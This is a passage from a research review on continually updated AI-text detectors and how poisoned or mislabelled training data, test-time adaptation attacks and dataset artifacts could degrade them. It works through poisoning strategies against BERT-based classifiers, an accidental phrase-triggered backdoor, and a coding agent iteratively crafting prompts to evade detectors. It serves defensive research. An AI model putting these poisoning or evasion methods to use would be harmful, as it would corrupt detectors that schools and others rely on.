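Slow damage could still escape the company's tests if the company compares each new version only with the previous one. Suppose it accepts any increase in the miss rate of up to one point, because the standard error is 0.7 points. An increase of 0.8 points every quarter would pass each time, and after two years the miss rate would have risen from 5% to 11.4%. If the company compared each version with the original 5%, it would find an increase of more than three standard errors by the third quarter. By then, undoing the latest update would remove only a third of the damage, so the company would also need to have kept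 the older versions.

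## Text detectors updated for new language models

Several research groups have built text detectors that learn continually and tested how well they keep up with new language models, but not how they respond to poisoning. Each design keeps something different from one update to the next, which affects where a poisoned text could do harm.

### How static detectors age

In *EvoBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how well detectors identify text from successive versions of the same language models. They ran 14 detection methods on text from 29 versions in seven model families. For each version, they used 150 human and 150 AI-generated texts from each of five kinds of writing, including news, stories and social media posts.

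The table gives the average AUROC over the five kinds of writing for Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, and RADAR, a supervised one. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random AI-generated text as more likely to be AI-generated than a random human-written one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Language model | Fast-DetectGPT, first version | Fast-DetectGPT, last version | RADAR, first version | RADAR, last version |
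|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 to April 2024) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 to the latest tested) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet (February to October 2024) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku (March to October 2024) | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 7B (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The standard error of each average is about 0.01 at this sample size, so the smallest changes could be chance. The fall for Claude Haiku is far too large to be chance. On social media posts, Fast-DetectGPT's score dropped from 0.75 to 0.39, worse than guessing. But the two Haiku versions belong to different generations, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, so the change between them was more than a routine update.

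Yu and colleagues conclude that all 14 methods struggle with evolving models, but the results vary a lot by model family. On later versions of GPT-4o, 13 of the 14 methods did worse on average, mostly by a few hundredths. In the Llama 3 family, 12 of the 14 did better, probably in part because some of the later models were much smaller and easier to detect.

They also added text from the first version of a model family to a supervised detector's training data. This raised its AUROC on later versions of GPT-4 by about 0.05, on GPT-4o by about 0.01, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by between 0.002 and 0.02. Training on one version therefore helps a detector with later ones, though often only a little. Mislabeled text from the first version would presumably make detection of later versions worse in the same way.

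### Updating with elastic weight consolidation

In *Multi-scale Feature Fusion-based Dynamic Framework using Continual Learning*, Sohail, Zan and colleagues describe what they believe is the first text detector designed to learn continually. It passes each text through DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model. One part of the network then detects patterns in short phrases, another detects patterns across the whole text, and a final classifier combines the two. They update the detector with EWC.

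The experiments used two public benchmarks, each divided into tasks by the date of the language models. TuringBench, which contains news articles and the output of 19 text generators, was split into six tasks. The first has only GPT-1, the second has versions of GPT-2, and the third includes GPT-3. DeepfakeTextDetect, which covers 27 models, was split into seven tasks, starting with GPT-J. Half of the text in every task is human-written. The order is only roughly chronological, since the last DeepfakeTextDetect task includes T0, a 2021 model, but comes after a task that includes GPT-3.5 Turbo.

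The detector's average accuracy was 95.78% on TuringBench and 92.39% on DeepfakeTextDetect. The same network without EWC was 5.88 and 7.98 points less accurate. Most of EWC's benefit came from retaining accuracy on the first task. The next table gives accuracy relative to a model trained offline, averaged over the updates.

| Measure | TuringBench, no EWC | TuringBench, EWC | DeepfakeTextDetect, no EWC | DeepfakeTextDetect, EWC |
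|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task, after later updates | 0.843 | 0.997 | 0.865 | 0.943 |
| Newest task | 1.023 | 1.002 | 0.974 | 0.949 |

EWC made the detector slightly worse at learning each new task, which is the usual price of stability.

Sohail and colleagues also report beating OpenAI's detector by 17 points on TuringBench, but this comparison seems to mix two different problems. *DeTeCtive* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the same 78.73% for OpenAI's detector, but as its accuracy at naming the source of a text, which is much harder than telling human from AI. For telling human from AI, *DeTeCtive* reports an average recall (the mean of the shares of human and AI texts classified correctly) above 99% for an ordinary classifier based on RoBERTa, another pre-trained language model. The results of Sohail and colleagues show that EWC is better than updating without protection, but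 not that it is better than retraining on everything.

Between updates, the developer has to keep the old parameters and their importance weights but does not need to keep any text. The labels come from the benchmarks, and the experiments include no deliberately mislabelled data.

### Adding new models to an attribution classifier

Other researchers train attribution classifiers, which identify the source of a text as either a person or a particular language model. Each new language model becomes a new class. These classifiers can serve as detectors if users treat every label except "human" as AI.

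Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, studied how to update detectors for new language models, using academic writing. They took human text from Wikipedia, preprints and e-books, and produced the AI text by having five language models polish it. They trained a classifier on the human text and the output of four models, then updated it to include the fifth. They repeated this with each model as the new one, regardless of when it was released. During each update, they kept fewer than 100 samples of the earlier data.

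The table shows average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Update method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.599 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.592 | 0.600 |
| iCaRL | 0.645 | 0.663 |
| BiC (corrects the output layer's bias) | 0.643 | 0.662 |
| Training on all six classes at once | 0.815 | 0.840 |

Even the best update method falls well short of training on all the data, but forgetting may not explain the whole gap. Sun, Liao and colleagues later got an average F1 of about 0.85 on the same data with iCaRL and RoBERTa (*When New Generators Arrive*, 2026). They stored 100 texts for each old class and may also have trained the networks differently.

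Liu and colleagues also tested updates with only 1, 5 or 20 examples of each class. The most stable method was prototype matching, which averages the features of a class's examples and assigns a new text to the class with the nearest average. More examples helped only a little, and performance fell quickly when two new models arrived instead of one. Other researchers have used prototypes to identify which language model wrote a student essay as new models appear one after another.

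Sun and colleagues' own method, RidgeFT, avoids forgetting by training the main network only once. They train it on the initial classes and then freeze it. A fixed transformation turns its output for each text into a list of 4,096 numbers, $z$. For each class $c$, the developer stores the number of texts and two sums,

$$A_c=\sum z z^{\top},\qquad q_c=\sum z$$

and can then delete the texts. To add a language model, the developer calculates its sums and solves for a new final layer by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights:

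$$W=\Big(\sum_c \omega_c A_c+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\big[\,\omega_1q_1,\;\omega_2q_2,\;\dots\big]$$

The weights $\omega_c$ stop classes with more texts from dominating. The classifier multiplies a new text's $z$ by $W$ and picks the class with the highest score.

In the main test, which added one language model to five existing classes, RidgeFT's average F1 was 0.886, compared with 0.849 for the best competing method. It scored 0.902 on the old classes and 0.804 on the new one. In a longer test, Sun and colleagues started with three classes and added Moonshot, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini in turn. On academic writing, F1 for the newest class was 0.814, 0.729 and 0.799 after the three updates.

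The labels in both attribution studies come from how the researchers built or downloaded the datasets. Neither study reports a test with poisoned or deliberately mislabelled training data. Some labels could still be accidentally wrong, because the Wikipedia pages or preprints written since ChatGPT's release may contain AI-generated text.

### Adding texts to a reference database

DeTeCtive can adapt to new text without further training. Guo and colleagues first train a network to place texts by the same language model close together, texts by models from the same company somewhat farther apart, and human texts farther still from AI ones. They store the network's output for each training text in a database with the text's label. To classify a new text, the detector finds the most similar entries in the database and takes a vote of their labels.

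The developer adapts the detector by adding labelled examples of the new text to the database. On DeepfakeTextDetect, this raised average recall from 82.60% to 89.63% for unfamiliar kinds of writing, but only from 92.19% to 93.03% for text from language models absent from training, perhaps because the network already detected their similarity to older models.

Guo and colleagues tested the detector against paraphrasing, which lowered average recall from 99.1% to 97.0% at worst. They credit this robustness partly to the vote, which can tolerate small changes to a text. These attacks altered the texts being judged, while the database kept its correct benchmark labels.

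### Where a poisoned text would do harm

The next table compares the effects a mislabelled text could have under each update method, based on how the methods work rather than on experiments.

| Update method | What the developer keeps | Likely effect of a mislabelled text | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old parameters and importance weights | Changes the parameters, and later penalties may preserve the change | Restore an earlier version |
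| Fine-tuning with stored samples | A few old texts | Changes the parameters, and does so again at each update if stored | Delete the text, restore an earlier version and retrain |
| Prototype matching | Average features of each class | Moves the average for its class | Recalculate the average |
| Ridge regression | Sums for each class | Stays in the sums for its class | Subtract its contribution |
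| Reference database | Features and label of every text | Votes for the wrong label on similar texts | Delete the entry |

With prototype matching, one mislabelled text moves the average of five examples a fifth of the way towards itself, but moves the average of 1,000 examples only a thousandth of the way.

RidgeFT's weighting has a similar effect. At the weighting Sun and colleagues recommend, each class counts about equally however many texts it has, so the harm depends on the share of a class that is poisoned. An attacker who mislabels 50 texts in a class of 500 would do about as much harm as one who mislabels 1,500 in a class of 15,000. In one test, RidgeFT's overall F1 stayed above 0.9 with only 5% of the new model's texts. Learning from so little data is useful to the company, but a few wrong labels in a small class could then affect the detector.

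Poison added to RidgeFT after the first stage can't damage the main network, which is frozen. But the final layer depends on sums over all the data, so a poisoned text has the same influence whether it arrives early or late. This resembles the all-time average in Kloft and Laskov's analysis, where old data never lose their weight. Removing a text's contribution is easy in principle, but the developer needs the text or its features to calculate it, and the method's main attraction is that the developer can delete the texts. Keeping separate sums for each source and quarter would let the developer remove a whole source later, but it would require more storage.

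Sun and colleagues also tried merging the $A_c$ matrices of all classes into one and storing it at lower numerical precision. Together, the two steps reduced storage from 782 to 46 mebibytes without lowering F1. However, after merging, the developer can no longer update old classes separately. This restriction would stop anyone from adding AI-generated text to the "human" class later, but it would also stop the detector from learning from newer human writing.

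With a reference database, the attacker would want to concentrate the poison. Suppose the detector takes a vote of the five most similar texts. If 10% of the entries near an essay are mislabeled at random, the vote will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. If half the nearby entries are mislabeled, it will be wrong half the time. An attacker could reach that level for one essay question with perhaps 100 texts, even in a database of 300,000, and accuracy on everything else would hardly change.

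### Mislabelled text from an older model

In the running example, suppose the company trained its detector in the first quarter on 5,000 correctly labelled texts from language model A. For the third-quarter update, it generates 10,000 AI texts, all from newer models. It also collects 10,000 texts from the web and labels them as human, but 100 of them were written by A and published under human names. These mislabelled texts make up only 0.5% of the update, but they are its only examples of A's writing.

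If the detector can't tell these 100 texts from A's other writing, the probability of "AI" that best fits the new data for A's texts is the share of them in the update that are labelled "AI". Without stored samples, that share is zero, so a detector that fit the update perfectly would pass everything A writes. With 50 correctly labelled texts from the first quarter, the share is 33%, and the detector would still classify A's writing as human. With 300, it is 75%. If the company retrained on all 5,000 old texts, it would be 98%, and the mislabelled texts would do almost no harm.

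A company that relies on stored samples therefore needs more correct texts from each old model than an attacker is likely to supply. Liu and colleagues' budget of fewer than 100 samples wouldn't be enough here.

A real update would usually not reach the perfect fit. EWC would limit changes to the parameters that mattered for A, and at 0.5% poison that might be enough for the detector to keep recognising A. In Liu and Ditzler's image experiments, flipping 1% of labels had no clear effect on an EWC learner, but flipping 5% had a large effect. Newer language models also write somewhat like A, so training on their correctly labelled texts would help the detector keep recognising A. The *EvoBench* results suggest that this could help substantially within a model family, as with GPT-4, or very little. The detector would be most likely to forget features that only A has.

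If misses for A did rise, the outcome would depend on how the company applies EWC, which Sohail and colleagues present in two versions. Their pseudocode includes a penalty for every earlier task, so the first-quarter parameters would continue to pull the detector back towards recognising A. Their main equation has only one penalty, centred on the previous task's parameters. By the fourth quarter, those parameters would already be damaged, and EWC would help to preserve the damage.

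### What carries over from images to text

The argument about model A requires only that the update contains no correct examples from the old task and that the detector can fit the wrong labels. It doesn't depend on whether the data are images or text, so the label-flipping result is the image result most likely to apply to text detectors.

PACOL and BrainWash both depend on tiny changes to pixels, which have no equivalent in text. PACOL's altered images imitate the gradient of mislabelled images from an earlier task. Gupta and colleagues planted a backdoor in a text classifier by adding ordinary words, but nobody seems to have shown that word changes can imitate the gradient of mislabelled text in the same way. An attacker may only need to flip labels, because a person can't easily see that an article labelled "human" is AI-generated, whereas a wrong label on a picture of a digit is easy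 to spot.

A text detector keeps the same two labels, human and AI, so it learns more about the general difference between them from every new task, which may protect its performance on older tasks. Attacks that block the learning of a new class, such as Kluss and Bunzel's, are more relevant to attribution classifiers, which identify the model that wrote a text. An attacker might label an old model's text as the output of a new one.

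It's less clear whether pre-training raises or lowers the risk. Many of the image experiments trained small networks from scratch, while these detectors start from models such as DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Such models already represent many features of language, so an update may need to change them less. Without any protection, Sohail and colleagues' detector kept about 85% of the offline model's accuracy on the first task, though a two-class detector would score 50% by guessing. But a pre-trained model can also learn a new pattern from few examples, so a few wrongly labelled texts may be enough to teach it a false one. If the developer freezes the pre-trained model, as Sun and colleagues do, poisoned updates can affect only the parts of the detector that come after it.

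There is still no direct evidence on how much poisoned data it would take to damage a continually updated text detector. None of the studies described here trained one on deliberately poisoned or mislabelled text, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Companies that sell detectors may have run such tests privately.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could take Sohail and colleagues' sequence of tasks, add GPT-2 texts labelled "human" to a later task, and measure how often the detector misses GPT-2 text after every update. A control run with the same texts labelled correctly would show how much of the change came from the labels. To learn much about current detectors, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with recent language models and poison levels that an outsider could realistically achieve.

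## Text detectors that learn from the texts they judge

The text detectors described so far need labelled text for every update, and collecting it takes time. Test-time adaptation avoids the wait by adjusting a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it judges. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) applied it to text detection, which they believe nobody had done before. Their detector is much harder to evade than a fixed one, but anyone who submits a text to it also supplies training data.

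### Learning from a batch of similar texts

Ren and colleagues address three changes that make a detector go out of date: humanising, new language models and drift in human writing. Labels are hard to get in all three cases, because a detector company doesn't know who wrote the texts users send it and can't be sure that anything published since 2022 was written by a person.

Their method relies on AI-generated texts resembling one another. One humanised essay may look human on its own, but a few hundred from the same humaniser will share patterns that a classifier can learn. They give the example of two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission. Unusually many of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize", which suggested that students had used AI to write the apologies too.

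The main version uses positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Here the labelled class is human writing. The training algorithm, called (TED)ⁿ, works roughly as follows:

1. Train a classifier to separate the known human texts from the unlabelled batch, as if the whole batch were AI-generated.
2. Use separate human and unlabelled texts to estimate what share of the batch is really human.
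3. Set aside that share of the batch, choosing the texts that the classifier scores as most human.
4. Train again on the known human texts and the rest of the batch, and repeat from step 2.

The estimate in step 2 assumes that only human texts get the highest scores. If 20% of known human texts and 6% of the batch score above 0.95, then about 6/20, or 30%, of the batch is human.

In an ideal case, this kind of learning finds every AI-generated text without a single labelled example of one. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the distribution of human writing, $\mathcal{A}$ that of familiar AI text and $\mathcal{B}$ that of new or humanised AI text, which appear in the batch in proportions $\lambda_H$, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$. The learner looks for the set $S$ of texts to call human that covers all of $\mathcal{H}$ and as little of the batch as possible. The share of the batch that falls in $S$ is

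$$\lambda_H+\lambda_A\,\mathcal{A}(S)+\lambda_B\,\mathcal{B}(S)$$

which reaches its minimum, $\lambda_H$, only when $S$ contains no AI text of either kind. The argument assumes that some classifier in the learner's repertoire can separate human from AI text perfectly, and that the human texts in the batch come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### Evading a fixed detector and an adapted one

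Ren and colleagues tested this on abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 to 2020 and versions rewritten by language models. They trained their own detectors by fine-tuning DistilBERT. To adapt them, they used 4,000 abstracts known to be human-written and an unlabelled set made from another 4,000 abstracts and their AI rewrites. In the unlabelled set, 75% of the sentences were AI-generated. They tested the detectors on similar texts that were not used for the adaptation.

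In one experiment, Claude Code, a coding agent, tried to evade a detector by writing prompts that tell a language model how to rephrase AI-generated abstracts. The agent tested each prompt on 15 abstracts, checked the detector's verdicts, and revised its prompts until most of the rewrites passed as human. The agent needed about ten prompts to evade the detector Pangram.

Pangram caught 94.7% of ordinary AI-generated abstracts but only 24.1% of the adversarial ones, while test-time adaptation caught 90.5% of the adversarial ones. Pangram missed only 10% of the style imitations in Epoch AI's test, but nobody had optimised the prompts for those imitations to evade it.

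They then ran further rounds against their own detectors. In each round, the supervised detector trained on labelled text from every earlier prompt, and Claude Code looked for a new prompt to beat it. Finding one became harder, taking 15 prompts in the second round and 35 in the third, but Claude Code still succeeded. In the last round, the supervised detector caught 30.8% of AI-generated sentences, while the adapted detector caught 99.0%.

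The adapted detector had an advantage in this test. Claude Code optimised its prompts against a version with a fixed unlabelled batch, and succeeded. The detector adapted to the new rewrites only after that. Ren and colleagues argue that their test is conservative because an evader facing a constantly adapting detector might never find a prompt that works, but they didn't test that scenario.

### False alarms

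The paper reports that all the detectors raised few false alarms in these tests, but its figures show that their false-alarm rates differed widely. In the last round, the adapted detector's average recall over human and AI sentences was 95.0%. It caught 99.0% of the AI sentences, so it must have passed 91.0% of the human ones and wrongly flagged 9%. The supervised detector's false-alarm rate was also about 9%. The same calculation for Pangram on the first adversarial prompt gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

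The rates aren't directly comparable because Pangram judged whole abstracts, while the other two judged single sentences, which are harder. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms but miss more AI-generated text. Still, a school couldn't use a detector that flags 9% of human writing the way it might use one that flags 0.5%. At the 9% rate, if a tenth of the sentences checked were AI-generated, about 45% of the flags would be wrong.

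### New language models and changing human writing

The next table compares a fixed supervised detector with adapted ones when the text changes without anyone trying to evade detection. The combined version also trains on labelled examples of the other class from before the change. These examples are Llama 3.3's text in the first row and human writing from 2010 in the second.

| Change | Measure | Supervised | Adapted, one labelled class | Adapted, combined |
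|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Llama 3.3 to gpt-oss-120b | AI text caught | 55% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| From 2010 to 2020 | Human sentences passed | 73.5% | 89.8% | 85.9% |

Commercial detectors can have the same problem with new language models. In a test by Ren and colleagues soon after GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, Pangram caught only 34% of the abstracts that the model rewrote. It did much better after an update in May. Pangram's own test in March had found a detection rate of 99.5%, and Ren and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. Their sample was only 100 abstracts, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

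To handle the change in human writing, they reversed the method and used AI-generated text as the labelled class. This kept false alarms low but made the detector worse at catching AI text. The combined version caught almost as much AI text as the supervised detector, and they expect it to work best in practice.

On RAID, a public benchmark with text from 11 language models, adaptation helped most when the model or the kind of writing changed. A fixed supervised detector trained on text from a Llama chat model caught 41% of the text from another model, MPT, while an adapted one caught 97%. For simple alterations such as swapped synonyms, the fixed detector caught 98% or 99%, and the adapted one usually did slightly worse.

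On the benchmark, adaptation barely reduced false positives when the detector moved from scientific abstracts to news, or from reviews to Reddit posts. Like the fixed detector, the adapted one wrongly flagged most human texts, about 86% of them. The paper attributes these errors to the data containing more AI text than human text. Another likely reason is that the unlabelled batch seems to have contained AI text from the new domain but human text only from the old one, so the detector could learn to treat the new domain itself as a sign of AI.

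### How much AI text the batch needs

A humaniser's output has to appear in the batch before the detector can adapt to it. Ren and colleagues added up to 15,000 adversarial sentences to a batch of 5,000 human and 15,000 ordinary AI sentences. As they added more, detection of the adversarial text rose quickly and approached the level for ordinary AI text. They also varied both kinds of AI text from zero to 15,000 sentences, and found that small amounts of each were enough for the detector to do much better than the supervised one.

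That is encouraging for a company whose users mostly submit human writing, since the main experiments used batches that were 50% or 75% AI-generated. But a student who writes their own prompt may be the only person in the batch using it. The detector would then have little to learn from, unless the text the prompt produced resembled other AI text.

The paper lists several other limits. A company would have to rebuild its systems to adapt a model to each batch. The experiments exclude text that a person and a language model wrote together, and they never change human and AI writing at the same time. No learning method would work if the two kinds of writing became indistinguishable.

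### What a dishonest submitter could do

Ren and colleagues note that test-time adaptation may be susceptible to data poisoning, but they didn't test this. In their experiments, the evader only tries to get its own text past the detector, and nobody submits texts to change how the detector treats other texts.

In the running example, an attacker who wants to influence what the detector learns currently has to get text into one of the company's training sources or win a dispute over a verdict. If the detector used test-time adaptation, the attacker could influence it just by submitting an essay.

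In the ideal case, extra unlabelled texts can't make the detector pass AI writing, because it treats a text as human only if the labelled human texts require it to. They could still cause false alarms. If the labelled set contains few essays by second-language writers, an attacker could submit many AI-generated essays in that style, and the detector might learn to flag the style. This might happen without an attacker if enough real students wrote that way, because human texts unlike the labelled ones also break the method's assumptions.

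A real classifier doesn't separate the classes perfectly, which could let an attacker cause misses too. Suppose that 60 texts in a batch of 1,000 score above 0.95 and that, as before, 20% of known human texts do. The estimate is then 60/0.2, or 300 human texts. If the attacker adds 40 AI-generated texts that also score above 0.95, the estimate rises to 100/0.2, or 500. Those 40 texts cause the learner to set aside 200 more texts than before, and at least 200 of the 500 will be AI-generated.

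This is close to the worst case. The algorithm compares several cut-offs and favours low estimates, so if the classifier already separated the other texts well, the attacker's 40 texts would raise the estimate by only about 40. The main version also leaves the set-aside texts out of training, whereas the combined version provisionally labels them "human" and trains on them, which could make it easier to mislead.

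### Attacks on unlabelled training images

No one seems to have tried such attacks on a text detector, but researchers have tried similar ones on image classifiers. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) studies classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. These classifiers guess labels for the unlabelled images, starting with those most like the labelled ones, and then train on these guesses.

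To make the classifier mislabel a particular image, the attacker picks a labelled image from the desired class, blends it into the target image in many small steps, and adds the blends to the unlabelled data. The classifier labels the first blend correctly. The next one is almost identical, so it gets the same label, and the label spreads along the chain until it reaches the target.

Carlini tested this on three image datasets with three of the most accurate learning methods of the time. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled images succeeded in 67% of trials, and poisoning 0.5% succeeded in 91%. Each combination of method and dataset had only eight trials, but the pattern across them is clear. Accuracy on other images stayed the same, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the attack. An attacker who didn't know any of the labelled images needed to poison about 1% of the data to succeed half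 the time.

More accurate learning methods were easier to attack, probably because they learn more from unlabelled data. More labelled examples often weakened the attack, but not always. With FixMatch, the most accurate method, the attack on CIFAR-10 worked in seven of eight trials whether there were 40 labelled images or 4,000.

Carlini proposed two defences. The first groups similar images and removes the largest group, which works only if the defender measures similarity in a way that exposes the chain of poisoned images. The second tracks how the classifier's predictions change during training. A poisoned image's label tends to change just after its neighbour's, while an ordinary image's label is influenced by many others. The second defence separated poisoned from clean images perfectly when the attack succeeded, and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of clean images when the attack failed.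 It requires training the classifier twice, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it.

This attack adapts fairly naturally to text, unlike those that hide tiny changes in pixels. An attacker could start with a human essay and have a language model replace one more sentence in each version until the whole essay was AI-generated. Nobody would normally read these unlabelled texts, so they wouldn't need to look unsuspicious. But (TED)ⁿ limits how many texts it treats as human, which might stop the "human" label from spreading from one version to the next.

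### Attacks on test-time adaptation

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu and colleagues (2023) attacked image classifiers that adapt to each batch of images before classifying it. The attacker alters their own images so that the classifier misclassifies someone else's unaltered image in the same batch. When the attacker controlled 5% of the batch, targeted attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruption.

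Many image networks are exposed in this way because they rescale each feature by its mean and spread across the batch, so a few extreme images change how the network processes all the others. *MedBN* (2024) proposes using the median instead of the mean, because a few extreme values barely change it. Ren and colleagues' detector uses DistilBERT, which rescales each text separately, so an attacker can't influence it this way. Poisoned texts could affect it only through training, so the 92% figure is weak evidence about text detectors.

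Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, tried to lower overall accuracy instead. They created poisoned images on a substitute model and fed them to classifiers using four adaptation methods. Accuracy fell substantially but later recovered. They tested four defences and found that adversarial training prevented the damage, but it reduced ordinary accuracy and took more computing time. The other three were image-processing steps such as JPEG compression, which have no obvious counterpart for text.

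These attacks may also be less dangerous than they look. *MedBN* mainly considers an attacker who knows the model, the defence, every image in the batch and even the correct labels. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) tested attacks under more realistic assumptions, without access to other users' images, and found adaptation methods more robust than earlier work had suggested. Someone submitting essays to a commercial detector would know even less, though they could still learn a good deal from its verdicts.

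### Testing the trade-off

The case for adaptation is strong if evasion is the only concern. In Ren and colleagues' test, a fixed commercial detector missed about three-quarters of the adversarial abstracts, so poisoning would have to do a lot of damage before an adapted detector caught less of this text than the fixed one. False alarms are a greater concern, because the adapted detector already had more of them and poisoning might make them target particular writers.

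Researchers could test this with the code that Ren and colleagues have released. They could replace 1%, 5% and 20% of the unlabelled batch with one of three kinds of material: texts chosen to inflate the estimate of human writing, chains of partly rewritten essays, or AI-generated imitations of one group's style. A control batch with the same number of ordinary AI texts would show how much of any change came from the attack. The researchers would then measure how often the detector missed other people's AI texts and how often it falsely flagged each group of human writers.

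They should also compare two ways of adapting. If the company starts from the same clean model for every batch, poison should stop having an effect once its batch is gone. If each adaptation starts from the previous one, small effects could add up, as they do in Kloft and Laskov's moving mean. An attack that needed 20% of a batch would be hard to carry out against a busy service, but one person with a few accounts could supply 1% of a batch of 10,000 essays.

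## Bad training data and attacks found in real systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers added the bad data themselves. Public datasets for text detectors also contain bad data that got in by accident, and recent audits have measured some of it. People have also attacked deployed learning systems, but the two best-known targets were a spam filter and a chatbot rather than text detectors.

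### Chatbot phrases in the AI samples

Two of the audits examined the DetectRL benchmark. It contains 56,000 AI-generated entries from four language models that are now several years old, as well as human-written abstracts, news reports, stories and reviews.

Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched the AI-generated entries for a chatbot's remarks to its user, which don't belong in the text. Typical examples are "Sure! Here is the academic article abstract:" and apologies for refusing a task. They read a sample, wrote search patterns for the phrases they saw, and ran the patterns over the whole benchmark.

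| Language model | Entries matching a pattern | Share of that model's entries |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 287 | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,990 | 14.2% |
| PaLM | 4,252 | 30.4% |
| Claude Instant | 13,796 | 98.5% |

These counts may be a little high, because some patterns look for words such as "review" that also occur in normal text.

Dingfelder and Riess then trained a RoBERTa detector on human text and the contaminated Claude text. Its overall accuracy on ordinary human and AI test texts was 99.9%. But when they put "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human texts, the detector classified only 68 (12.1%) as human. They trained another detector after removing the phrases from the training data, and it classified 544 (97.1%) as human.

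The first detector in effect had a backdoor that nobody had planted. The phrase triggered it, and a test on ordinary texts didn't reveal it. The backdoor makes human writing look AI-generated, so someone could use it to get another person's work flagged, but it wouldn't help a student hide AI use. Nearly every AI sample from Claude contained such a phrase, so the experiment doesn't show how few of these samples would have been enough to create the backdoor.

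A student would be more likely to delete the chatbot's opening line, and a detector that relied on that line might then miss the essay. Dingfelder and Riess tested for this by training detectors on Claude's abstracts and running them on other kinds of writing and on text from other language models. The detector trained on contaminated abstracts had an AUROC of 0.878 whether or not the test texts had been cleaned. Training on cleaned abstracts gave slightly lower scores, 0.846 and 0.854. They conclude that the chatbot's phrases don't affect how well a detector generalises. But some of the test texts came from models that rarely produce these phrases, so cleaning would have changed those texts little. The test is weak evidence about how well a detector would identify Claude's own abstracts with the opening line removed.

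### AI text labelled "human"

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found a more basic error in DetectRL, a benchmark that comes as a raw corpus and as ready-made training and test sets. In one of the test sets, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled "human" contain AI-generated text. The matching training set has the same error in 10,847 of 32,574 records. Shill and Nandi confirmed this by tracing the records back to the raw corpus and comparing the texts' three-character sequences. The paper's main text describes the reverse error, human text labelled "machine", but the appendix is more likely to be right because it gives the counts and the checks.

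The share is almost exactly a third in both sets, which suggests a mistake in the program that assembled them. Undisclosed AI writing is an unlikely cause, at least for the abstracts, because *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), which uses DetectRL in its experiments, dates the human abstracts to between 2002 and 2017, before ChatGPT was released.

No one seems to have measured how much these labels harm a detector. Shill and Nandi avoided the faulty sets by sampling from the raw corpus. Dingfelder and Riess probably didn't use the faulty sets either, because a detector could hardly reach 99.9% accuracy if a third of the "human" test texts were AI-generated.

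A rough calculation suggests that the wrong labels would do less harm to training than to testing. If the training set also had 32,574 texts correctly labelled "AI", about three in four of its AI-generated texts would have the right label. A detector that couldn't tell the mislabelled texts from the others would learn to give AI text about a 75% probability of being AI, so it would still flag such text at the usual 50% threshold.

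If a third of the "human" texts in a test set were AI-generated, a perfect detector would seem to have a false-alarm rate of 33%. A company that wanted a rate of 1% might raise the threshold until the detector flagged only 1% of the "human" texts. All of the flagged texts would be in the mislabelled third, so the detector would catch only about 3% of the AI-generated texts there. If other AI text scored similarly, the company would release a detector that missed about 97% of it.

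### Line breaks as a sign of human writing

A dataset can mislead a detector even when every label is correct. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific text from six public resources. They trained a simple linear classifier on 27 features, such as sentence length and punctuation, but gave it no information about which words a text contained. On the three sets of abstracts from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers, the classifier's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.951 and 0.997.

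The classifier did so well because the creators of these datasets had collected human and AI texts with different formatting. The human abstracts kept the line breaks from their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the language models had returned each abstract as one unbroken block. In one dataset, a rule that labels a text human if it contains a double space is 99% accurate.

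The fault also passed from one dataset to the next. The three sets come from a benchmark called M4 and two later competitions that built on it, and each later set reused human texts from the one before it. In the latest version, the difference in double spaces was gone, but 90.6% of human abstracts still contained line breaks, compared with 26.3% of AI-generated ones. A company that adds newer AI text to an old human collection could repeat the mistake at every update.

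Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa on each arXiv set. It scored at least 0.995 on held-out texts from the same set, but only 0.333 on four other benchmarks whose human and AI texts have similar formatting. A detector that gives every text the same label would also score 0.333 on a balanced test. Removing the formatting differences before training raised the average score on those benchmarks to 0.652, which is still poor, so the formatting was only part of the problem.

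The same thing could happen to the example company if it took all of its human text from one website. It might avoid the problem by luck if it used DeBERTa, another pre-trained language model, which discards line breaks before it processes a text and so couldn't learn the shortcut. But DeBERTa scored only 0.687 to 0.773 on the three arXiv sets, so a company comparing the two detectors on those sets would have picked RoBERTa.

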